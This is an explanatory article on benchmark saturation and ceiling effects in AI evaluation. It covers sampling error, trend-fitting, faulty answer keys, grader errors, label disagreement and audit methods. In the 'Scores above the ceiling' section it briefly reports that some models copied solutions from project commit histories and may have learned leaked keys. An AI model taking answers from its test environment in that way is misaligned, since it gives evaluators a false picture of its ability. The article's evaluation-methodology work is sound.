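# Benchmark saturation and ceiling effects in AI evaluation

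## What a benchmark score is and how scores become a trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare the abilities of AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and forecasters plot them over time to estimate how fast the field is progressing. However, many benchmarks contain tasks that no competent system can get right, because the reference answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the grading is faulty. The highest score a competent system can reach on these benchmarks is therefore below 100%, and people seldom know exactly what it is.

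### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task, with the rule for grading an answer to it. The answer key holds the reference answers or, for programming tasks, the test programs that a solution must pass. The grader checks a system's output against the key. The grader may be a few lines of code, a suite of tests or a second language model. The observed score, written s, is the fraction of all items that the grader marks correct.

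Terms vary between groups. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for what most people call a benchmark and "trial" for a single attempt at an item.

GPQA Diamond, a simple example, has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. To run it, an evaluator needs the questions, a prompt with instructions for how to reply, and a script that finds the chosen letter in the reply. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs many of these tests. Its essay *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations and finds that, even for this test, each uses a different prompt, and default settings for the randomness of replies range from 0 to 1.

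The prompt is one part of the harness, the full set-up used to test a system. The harness also includes the tools the system may use, the number of attempts it gets and its token budget, the amount of text it may produce (a token is a word or part of one). A tight budget alone can spoil a result. The open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, and Epoch AI had to drop several hosting companies from its comparison because they cap replies below what a model needs.

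The harness matters most when the system has to carry out a task rather than answer multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems, and the grader runs the system's code against a suite of tests. The system works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and instructions and feeds back the results. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moves GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Earlier, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately plain scaffold, when the best public scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%. Because a score depends on both the system and its harness, some of a rise from one year to the next may come from better scaffolds or bigger budgets.

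### Sampling error

A hypothetical test has 200 items, each with a short written answer that a grader marks right or wrong. A system that gets 100 items right scores 50%, and one that gets 180 right scores 90%.

How far could luck have moved those figures? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. A different draw of 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The typical size of that difference is the sampling error, or standard error, and for items marked simply right or wrong it is

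standard error = √(s(1−s)/n)

where n is the number of items. At a score of 50% on the invented test this comes to √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. At 90% it comes to √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 points. The usual 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the first score stands for something between about 43% and 57%, and the second for something between about 86% and 94%. More items help only slowly: to halve the error, the test would have to grow to 800.

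Comparisons between systems are even less certain than single scores, because both scores carry an error. If two systems score 88% and 90%, the standard error of the gap is 3.1 points, which is larger than the gap. Miller recommends comparing the systems item by item, which reduces the error when the same items are hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the error here falls to 2.2 points, but a two-point lead is still weak evidence of a real difference. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library for such comparisons, reports that a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise and that most of the literature gives scores without error bars.

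Epoch AI tested one model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 items, the differences were not statistically significant. The formula gives a standard error of 3 points in that range. Someone who saw only the lowest and highest averages might well have reported the difference as progress.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but some benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test of that kind, Miller found that the proper standard error was about three times the simple one. The formula also applies to only one of two quantities that people often confuse. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a system's accuracy on the fixed items of a benchmark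 from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula suits the wider universe. It overstates the uncertainty for the fixed items, where the only randomness is in the system's own replies and can be averaged out over repeated trials.

Repeated trials cannot correct for a wrong answer key. If the key for item 57 is wrong, a system that answers correctly is marked wrong on every trial. The error bar covers only sampling error, so it can be narrow and correctly computed even when errors in the key have lowered the score by five points.

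### From single scores to a trend

To turn scores into a trend, a forecaster plots the frontier score over time, which at each date is the best score any system had reached by then. The forecaster then fits a curve to the points and extends it past the last one.

The frontier score is a running maximum, so it can only stay level or rise. It also slightly favours lucky results, because if ten equally able systems take the test in the same month, the chart records only the luckiest one's score. A running maximum also leaves few data points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and kept the running maximum on five well-known benchmarks, which left between seven and ten points per benchmark.

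Pimpale and colleagues used past data to compare six methods of forecasting benchmark scores. The most direct method fits a curve from release date to score, and its forecasts of later frontier scores were typically off by 12.5 percentage points. A two-step method was typically off by 9.5 points. It fits a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies, and then a curve from that rating to the benchmark score. Using the two-step method, they forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified and agents in a plain scaffold would solve 54%.

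Both methods use the same shape of curve, an S lying on its side, and the reason for that shape is in the items. Designers usually pick items that run from accessible to very hard, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes. Suppose that all 200 items of the invented test are sound, that most are of middling difficulty, and that the best system improves by the same amount every half-year. Each step up brings a new band of items within reach:

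| Half-year | Items newly within reach | Total solved | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 20% |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 60 | 160 | 80% |
| 5 | 30 | 190 | 95% |
| 6 | 10 | 200 | 100% |

The system solves few new items at first, then many, then few again. Its gain shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then to 5, although it improved as much in the last half-year as in the third one. So a flattening score doesn't prove that ability is flattening, even on a flawless test.

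Real systems do not clear items in neat bands. They have some chance on each, and the standard account of that chance comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. In its simplest version, which *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses, every model has an ability θ and every item a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

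chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is one half. Averaging these chances over all the questions in a benchmark gives a smooth S-shaped curve of score against ability, which is wider when the difficulties are more spread out. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a short essay, describes the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the score rises steeply within a narrow range of ability and is flat on either side. If their difficulty varies a great deal, the score rises gradually over a wide range, but there are few questions at any one level.

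### The logistic curve, the floor and the logit

The S-curve that forecasters use most often is the logistic curve. For a score that changes with time t it reads

s(t) = g + (c − g)/(1 + e^−k(t−t₀))

Here g is the lower limit, c is the upper limit, k sets how steeply the curve rises, and t₀ is the date when the curve is halfway between the limits and rising fastest.

The lower limit is the floor, the score a system reaches by guessing. With four options per question the floor is 25%, so a system that knew nothing would get about 50 items right on a four-option version of the invented test. The test as described requires written answers, so its floor is close to zero. The upper limit should be the ceiling, the score of a system that gets every sound item right. In practice, forecasters often use 100% instead, as Pimpale and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025)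 also use curves that run from 0 to 100% in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and mention in a footnote that errors in a benchmark could make scores level off below 100%.

A logistic curve with a floor of zero and an upper limit of 100% becomes a straight line when its scores are converted to logits. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% has even odds and a logit of 0. Logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to scores of 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so above 50%, equal steps in the logit correspond to smaller and smaller steps in the score. The straight line is easy to extend to future years. If the frontier on the invented test stood at 50%, 73% and 88% in three successive years, extending the line would give 95% for the fourth year and 98% for the fifth.

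Real frontiers do not all follow the same shape. Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (which is similar but asymmetric) and a straight line to each of his five benchmarks. He chose among them with a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logistic curve did best on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where it levelled off at 94%, and on GPQA Diamond, where it levelled off at 92%. The straight line did better on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the best curve levelled off at 104%, a score that no system can reach.

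These results deserve only modest trust. The MMLU curve has four free parameters fitted to seven points, and it fit only slightly better than the straight line. The evidence for a bend in GPQA Diamond is much stronger, though it comes from eight points. Sandberg (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-curves often fit past data closely but forecast poorly, unless the data run from before the steepest point to well after it.

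Taken at face value, the 92% means that the best systems keep getting about 16 of the test's 198 questions wrong. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* now counts GPQA as clearly saturated, which roughly means that it no longer separates the best systems. Those last 16 questions could be very hard, or they could be broken.

The same puzzle arises on the invented test if the frontier reaches 90% in the fourth year and stays there in the fifth, when the ruler gave 95% and 98%. Sampling error is too small to explain the second miss. Perhaps progress has slowed, and the 20 remaining items are sound questions that systems cannot yet answer. Perhaps systems are improving as fast as ever, but all 20 items either have a wrong answer in the key or are impossible to answer. The 20 could also be a mix, say 8 hard items and 12 flawed ones. The chart shows the same flat line at 90% in each case, so nobody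 can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

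## What the ceiling of a benchmark is

Suppose someone checks those last 20 items and finds them all faulty, while the other 180 are sound. With some kinds of fault, no competent system can score above 90%. With others, a system can still earn points on the faulty items, and the ceiling depends on how many.

### The formula

The fault share, ε, is the fraction of items that are faulty, here 20/200 or 0.1. The sound accuracy, p, is the fraction of sound items that a system answers correctly. A third quantity, q, is the chance that the system's answer matches the key on a faulty item, whether or not the answer is correct.

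Of n items, (1−ε)n are sound, and the system answers a fraction p of them correctly. The remaining εn are faulty, and its answers match the key on a fraction q of those. Adding the two and dividing by n gives the expected score:

s = (1−ε)p + εq

The ceiling, c, is the expected score of a system that makes no mistakes on sound items, so p = 1:

c = 1 − ε + εq

The q in this second formula has to come from a system that has not learned the faulty key. Otherwise every benchmark would have a ceiling of 100%, since anyone with a copy of the key can reproduce it.

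The value of q depends on the fault. In the four-option version of the invented test, if the key names a wrong option and the system picks the true one, the system never matches the key on the faulty items, and the ceiling is 90%. If no option is right, perhaps because the question refers to a missing figure, the system can only pick at random. It then matches the key on about 5 of the 20 faulty items, and the ceiling is 92.5%.

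| What the system does on the 20 faulty items | q | Score with all 180 sound items right | Sound items right at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer against a wrong key | 0 | 90% | 180 |
| Picks at random among four options | 0.25 | 92.5% | 175 |
| Guesses between two readings of the question | 0.5 | 95% | 170 |
| Has memorised the key | 1 | 100% | 160 |

The last column uses the formula in reverse, to infer a system's real mistakes from its score. A system that scores 90% may have made no real mistakes, or it may have failed on 20 of the 180 sound items (one in nine).

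Differences in q can also reverse a ranking. A flawless system that never matches a wrong key scores 90% on this test, while a rival that gets 165 sound items right and repeats all 20 errors in the key scores 92.5%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that in image-recognition test sets where label errors are common, choosing a model by the original labels is more likely to miss the one that does best on corrected labels.

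With written answers, q also depends on the grader. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that is missing. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the grader, a language model called Omni-Judge, marked the reply wrong because the answer key gives 23, which a made-up number could have matched.

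Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn−1 divides m²+n². The answer key lists four pairs, but there are more, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. The grader Omni-Judge accepted it, while another grader, GPT-5 mini, followed the key as instructed and rejected it. On that item q is 1 with Omni-Judge and 0 with GPT-5 mini, so the ceiling can depend on the grader even when the questions are the same.

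Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give enough detail to estimate q in practice. They checked 300 items of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and removed or relabelled 27. The average number of errors per model then fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so the average model had missed only about 5 of the 27 faulty items and matched the key on the other 22, which puts q near 0.8. On SVAMP, a similar set, 30 of 300 items were faulty and the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so q was about 0.5. The two sets have almost the same share of faulty items, yet the formula gives ceilings of about 98% for GSM8K and 95% for SVAMP. Both ceilings may be a little high, because the models could have seen some of the keys in training.

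A system can easily guess the intended answer despite many of these faults. One GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". It has no correct answer, but a system may well guess which number the writer meant.

Each faulty item has its own q. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) extends the curve from item response theory to give every item its own upper limit, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. The ceiling of a benchmark is the average of these limits. Land and Bikel fitted these curves to the answers of 114 models and found a limit above 0.999 for about two thirds of the items. A low limit suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because the item may instead be too hard for the strongest models in the sample.

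### Four figures that people mistake for the ceiling

The nominal maximum of 100% is the easiest candidate for the ceiling to rule out, at least until someone cleans the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues produced "platinum" versions of fifteen older benchmarks, on which 100% is supposed to be attainable. To save labour, they inspected only items that at least one model got wrong, so a faulty item stays in the set if every model's answer matched the key. Those models lose no points on it, but a more careful system that noticed the flaw would lose one. The ceiling of a cleaned benchmark could therefore be 100% for today's systems and slightly lower for better ones.

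A benchmark's ceiling can be higher than the best score so far, even when progress has slowed. By February 2026 the frontier score on SWE-bench Verified had gained only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had software engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found about 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. If the other 418 tasks in the benchmark are sound and no system can pass a faulty one, the ceiling is 83.6%, less than three points above the best score.

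The leading systems may still have room to improve, even though their scores look close to the ceiling. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a system that scored 80.9% also got 31 of its passes on such tasks, it solved only about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%.

Pass@N is the share of items that a system solves at least once in N attempts. An item that a model never solves in many attempts may still be solvable, so writing it off is risky. In OpenAI's audit, o3 attempted each task 64 times, and reviewers found no fault in about 56 of the 138 tasks that it did not solve reliably. It had solved some of these occasionally, but the rest may have been too hard for it.

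Pass@N can also overestimate the ceiling. On the four-option test, a system that makes a new random guess on each attempt at a faulty item has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of matching the key at least once in ten attempts. If it answers all the sound items correctly, its pass@10 would be 99.4% on a test whose ceiling is 92.5%.

The human score causes the most confusion. In natural language inference, a long-standing test of language understanding, a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, took 1,599 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. To estimate a human score, they had a separate group label 200 of the pairs. That group's majority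 answer matched the original answer key 66% of the time, and the best models scored 67%.

By those numbers, the models had reached human level, and the high sixties looked like the limit. When the researchers graded against the majority of the 100 new labels instead, the human score rose to 86%, and the best model got 64%. The models had trained on labels from the same source as the old key, so they may have learned that source's labeling patterns as well as the task.

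People also make mistakes when they check an answer key. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, estimates its ceiling at 97.1%, based on 197 clips that one person listened to. Three of that person's verdicts turned out to be wrong on a second hearing. Errors of this size hardly matter while the best model scores 86%, but they would matter a good deal if it scored 96%.

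### When qualified people disagree

Most of the cases so far involved a mistake, but some questions divide people who have read them carefully and understood them. An answer key that allows only one answer per question then caps the score even though nobody made a mistake. Researchers call such disagreement human label variation, as in Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). Most of the evidence for it comes from language inference.

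In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such disagreement is only noise. For each of about 500 sentence pairs, they asked 50 people to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If people differ only through carelessness, their ratings should cluster around a single value. For each pair, the researchers fitted one bell curve to most of the ratings, then a mixture of several, and checked which better predicted the ratings they had held back.

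One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs, but 20% had a sizeable second cluster, and in general the extra clusters helped to predict the held-back ratings. In one case, people disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The ratings spread further apart when people saw a whole paragraph than when they saw a sentence or a single word. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call that result exploratory, because a paragraph is also more work to read.

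Two pairs from the data of Nie and colleagues show how hard it is to tell a mistake from a real disagreement. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether it follows that she is listening to music. In the other, a person is gliding under a huge parachute, and the question is whether it follows that the person is "falling to safety". Three of the five original labellers said yes in both cases, so the answer key for both is "follows". Of 100 new labellers, 93 said that the music does not follow, so the old key was wrong and can be corrected. The new labels for the parachute split 50 to 50, so no correction can repair that item as long as the key holds only one answer.

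Suppose that qualified people split 60 to 40 between two answers on 20 items of the invented test, and that the key records the majority vote of five labellers. By chance, that vote will go to the less popular answer in 32% of cases. A system that always gives the more popular answer will therefore match the key on 68% of these items, on average. If it matches the key on every other item, its expected score is 96.8%, which is the ceiling. If opinion splits evenly, the ceiling is 95%.

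Nie and colleagues found that the models of the time were right on about 90% of the pairs where people agreed most and on little more than half of those where they agreed least. Most of the remaining errors were therefore on contested items, and the researchers doubted that continuing to compare models on those items was useful. They proposed comparing a system's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers instead. Two separate groups of 100 people produce very similar spreads, so a system could in principle do well on this measure, though none came close in 2020. The method needs 100 labels per item, and few benchmark builders will pay for that many when each label needs an expert.

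### Scores above the ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks with 731 in its public part, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after judging about 30% of the tasks broken. If no system could pass a broken task, the ceiling would be about 70%, but the best score was already 80.3%.

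Since p cannot be more than 1, q must be at least (s − 1 + ε)/ε, which is 0.34 here. Even a system that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones.

Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. These tasks do not lower the ceiling, because a complete fix also passes. OpenAI's human reviewers found 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4% where the problem they named most often was weak tests. Excluding those leaves 24.7% of tasks broken and a ceiling of about 75%. The same arithmetic gives about 77% for a parallel review that relied on AI agents, and both ceilings are too low to explain 80.3%.

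The estimated share of faulty tasks may be too high, because reviewers may wrongly call a task impossible when they cannot see how anyone would solve it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the results of an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, so a score of 80.3% could be ordinary.

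A more worrying explanation is that the answer key has leaked. One task in SWE-bench Verified requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered which version of the software introduced the parameter. Answers can also leak through the test environment. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

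A system can also match a faulty answer key without any leak. The tests for another task import a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the task description. OpenAI concedes that some models might guess it, and it is the sort of name a programmer would choose.

A system may also match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. An SVAMP problem mentions 14 bags, 28 cookies and 86 candies and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The key says 2, presumably because the writer meant to ask how many cookies were in each bag. A system that skims the problem and answers that more usual question gets the point, but would lose it by reading the problem properly.

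A model can learn labellers' habits in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the majority view of their raters matched the original key on 79 of 100 pairs from the dataset SNLI. BERT, an early language model, matched the key on 89. The researchers had removed those 100 pairs from BERT's training data, so it had not memorised them and had most likely learned how SNLI's labellers tend to answer.

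A score above the supposed ceiling therefore shows that the ceiling was calculated with too low a q or too high an ε. It isn't evidence of exceptional ability, because the ceiling already assumes a perfect record on the sound items. A small excess may just be luck. On the four-option test with 20 unanswerable items, a perfect system would beat its ceiling of 92.5% by guessing in more than a third of runs, though it would reach 95% in only about one run in 70.

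Evaluators have to check the faulty items one by one to find out which explanation is right. If a system reproduces an arbitrary name from a hidden test, it has probably seen the answer. If it answers a badly worded sum the way the writer intended, it has probably just guessed well. Land and Bikel made a similar comparison of reward models, which developers use to score the replies of other models. One reward model agreed with the answer key on 78% of the items that looked mislabelled, against 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Land and Bikel say that the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

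### Limits set by equipment

A sound item can still be out of reach if the test setup can't run it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, citing Epoch AI's analysis, reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If the missing 23 count as failures, the highest possible score is 95.4%, and faulty items could lower it further. If they are excluded, the score covers a different set of tasks from scores on all 500.

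Bugs in a test environment can stop a system from finishing a task, and so can the reply caps of some hosting companies. If a fraction u of the sound items cannot run or finish, the ceiling becomes

c = (1−ε)(1−u) + εq

On the invented test with 20 wrong keys, 9 sound items that never finish would lower it from 90% to 85.5%.

Such a limit can change from one laboratory to the next, unlike a wrong answer key. Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosting services and got about 80% from some of them and less than 40% from others. A trend line that mixes results from good and bad set-ups therefore includes scores with different ceilings.

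Failures caused by token budgets are harder to classify. A task whose software will not start is impossible for every system, but a task that exhausts one system's budget may fit easily within another's. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the organisation's own runs of the coding benchmark, in which the prompt states the available budget so a system can plan for it. Failing to finish within the budget is then at least partly the system's fault, so it would be wrong to subtract all such tasks from the ceiling.

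## How faulty items get in and how many there are

Most faulty items come from ordinary mistakes, such as writing down the wrong answer, leaving out a condition, or reusing a test program written for another purpose. Auditors have found no faults in some small logic tests, and faults in about a third of the items in a well-known coding benchmark. The benchmarks differ in quality, but the auditors also used different methods, some of which find many more faults than others.

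### Where the faults come from

A wrong answer key can come from someone who knows the subject well. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name (HLE), with 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. One concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes each token and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asks what share of proposals the target should accept when the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 1, on the grounds that proposing and checking tokens run slightly differently on the hardware, so their results don't match exactly. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The question writer seems to have had a real machine in mind, so the original answer might have been right if the question had been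 clearer.

Other questions have no right answer. Vendrow and colleagues found an MMLU question about a curve "given parametrically by the equations" that omits the equations. The reading test SQuAD2.0 deliberately includes questions that can't be answered from its passages, to test whether a system will decline to answer. One of them is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker apparently made it by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question.

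The tests in coding benchmarks can reject correct solutions. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Each task pairs a bug report with the tests that came with the original fix. The programmers wrote those tests to check their own change and had no reason to allow for other ways of fixing the bug. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems, but the task describes only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

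A test can even require the wrong behaviour. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made its "is not one of" check work like "is one of". SWE-Bench Pro copied tests from the version with the bug, so a solution has to report that 3 is one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4 to pass.

Some items work at first and break later. OSWorld tests whether a system can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. When the sites changed, the grading scripts could no longer find the parts of the page they were meant to check, which lowered measured performance on the browser tasks by an estimated 28%.

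Finally, a grader can reject a right answer to a good question. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". A few lines of code would fix that, but answers to harder questions are harder to compare. For one problem in Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level set, the key gives the answer as the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 answered with n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal for every n, but confirming this took two mathematicians, with help from several language models. The grader Omni-Judge marked GPT-5 wrong because the expressions looked different.

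Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini as graders of the same answers. The two graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of those cases. Excluding cases with a faulty problem or answer key, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. The gap between the graders' scores also tended to grow with problem difficulty. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest of four tiers and 12 points lower on the hardest. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place among the five models tested.

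Neither grader could handle items that don't fit the format. Omni-MATH has 115 problems that ask for a proof, and the answer key for these may contain only a phrase such as "Yes, proven". Another 54 ask for an estimate, which earns human contestants points based on how close it is. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points in the contest, but the grader marked it wrong.

### Why hard benchmarks attract faults

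People who build hard benchmarks often test each submitted question on current models and keep only those the models get wrong. HLE used this kind of filter. The filter removes easy questions but lets most faulty ones through, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will usually be marked wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 2,000 questions, of which 100 (5%) are faulty. The models fail 95% of the faulty questions and 20% of the sound ones, so the filter keeps 95 faulty questions and 380 sound ones. The finished benchmark has 475 questions, 20% of them faulty, which is four times the share among the submissions.

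In general, if a fraction ε of the submissions is faulty and the filter keeps a fraction a of the faulty questions and a fraction b of the sound ones, then

fault share after filtering = εa/(εa + (1 − ε)b)

Better models make this worse. As they improve, they fail fewer sound questions, so b falls, while a stays high because the wrong keys are as wrong as before:

| Sound questions that the models fail | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Fault share of the benchmark |
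|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 | 95 | 9% |
| 20% | 380 | 95 | 20% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 1% | 19 | 95 | 83% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row. A benchmark built today with the same process as one from three years ago could therefore have a much higher fault share, only because the filtering models are better.

The calculation assumes that nobody checks the questions after the filter. A thorough check can remove most of the faulty ones, but the questions that pass the filter are those that take experts longest to check. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who reviewed submissions to HLE spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

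### How auditors look for faults

The simplest way to audit a benchmark is to have qualified people rework a random sample of its items. MMLU-Redux (2024) did this by hand for 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, though in virology the share was 57%. If no system could match the faulty answer keys, the ceiling would be 93.5%, close to the 94% at which Krakauer's curve for MMLU levelled off. Systems can match some of them, so the true ceiling is probably a little higher.

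Checking a random sample gives an estimate for the whole benchmark, but its accuracy depends on the reviewers. Experts get hard questions wrong, so an auditor who counts every disagreement with the key as a fault will overestimate the number of faults. Experts can also agree with a wrong key, perhaps because they share the question writer's misconception, and the auditor then misses the fault. Manual checking also takes a lot of work. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) points out that MMLU alone has 14,000 questions in fields from chemistry to philosophy, and that grading faults take the most work to find because reviewers have to read the systems' answers as well as the questions.

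Auditors often save labour by using software to choose which items to check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this in 2021 for ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Their software flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability, and paid workers then checked the flagged items and confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in each test set were wrong. The figure was at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

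These errors can affect rankings. On ImageNet's original labels, the larger network ResNet-50 scores higher than the smaller ResNet-18. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 would score higher if mislabelled images were about 6% more common. A larger network has more capacity to learn the labellers' systematic mistakes, and repeating those mistakes raises its score on the original labels.

Counts like these, including the one by Vendrow and colleagues, are lower bounds, because nobody inspects a faulty item if every model's answer matches the answer key. The counts miss even more faulty items when the models have seen the key in training.

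Reviewers can miss faulty items even when they read every one. For Omni-MATH, a mathematician went through all 4,428 problems twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading. When Ballon and colleagues later sampled 100 cases in which the two graders disagreed, they found another 14 faulty items, 11 of them with wrong or incomplete answer keys. The mathematician had checked whether each problem could be solved and graded, which is much quicker than solving it but can miss errors in the answers.

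The method that takes the least work is to audit only the items that good models fail. Faults are concentrated there, so reviewers find many per hour. But the share of faulty items in this group can't be applied directly to the rest of the test. If reviewers find that 60% of the 50 hardest items in a 500-item test are faulty, they have found 30 faulty items, or 6% of the test. The method also misses faults that help a system, such as tests so weak that a wrong solution passes. And reviewers who know that a strong model failed an item may be more likely to blame the item.

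### Real mistakes among the faulty items

Vendrow and colleagues drew samples of 109 to 600 items from fifteen benchmarks that most researchers considered saturated. They wanted to test the common assumption that faulty items caused all of the last few percent of errors.

Reviewers found no faults in two of three logic sets. At the other extreme, they removed 352 of 600 questions from VQA v2.0, a test about photographs. One of these asked whether a baby was wearing socks, but the photograph didn't show whether it was. In three reading-comprehension sets, they removed 41, 66 and 86 of 250 questions, mostly because they were open-ended and no answer key could list every acceptable reply.

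Excluding VQA, whose answers they had to relabel from scratch, they changed or removed 336 of 3,062 items (11%). They corrected the answer key for 26 of these and removed the other 310 because the questions were badly written. Checking only for wrong answers would have missed most of the faults in these benchmarks.

On most of the benchmarks, bad items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But the models also made real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned sets none scored 100%. One question describes someone who couldn't find a spoon and stirred their coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, gave the wrong answer when asked what "it" refers to. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

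These models were from January 2025, and newer ones may well get such questions right. The finding still matters when a score stops at 95%, because it shows that a benchmark can have many faulty items while the systems it tests also have real weaknesses. Researchers had stopped using some of these tests because they assumed the remaining errors came only from faulty items, so developers had little reason to fix the weaknesses.

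### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a hard benchmark with few known faults, probably because its builders also filtered for agreement among experts. Two specialists answered each question in the full collection and matched the answer key only 65% of the time, which suggests that up to 35% of the questions were faulty. But in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist's own comments showed that the mistake was theirs, which lowers the upper limit to 26%. The Diamond set includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear error.

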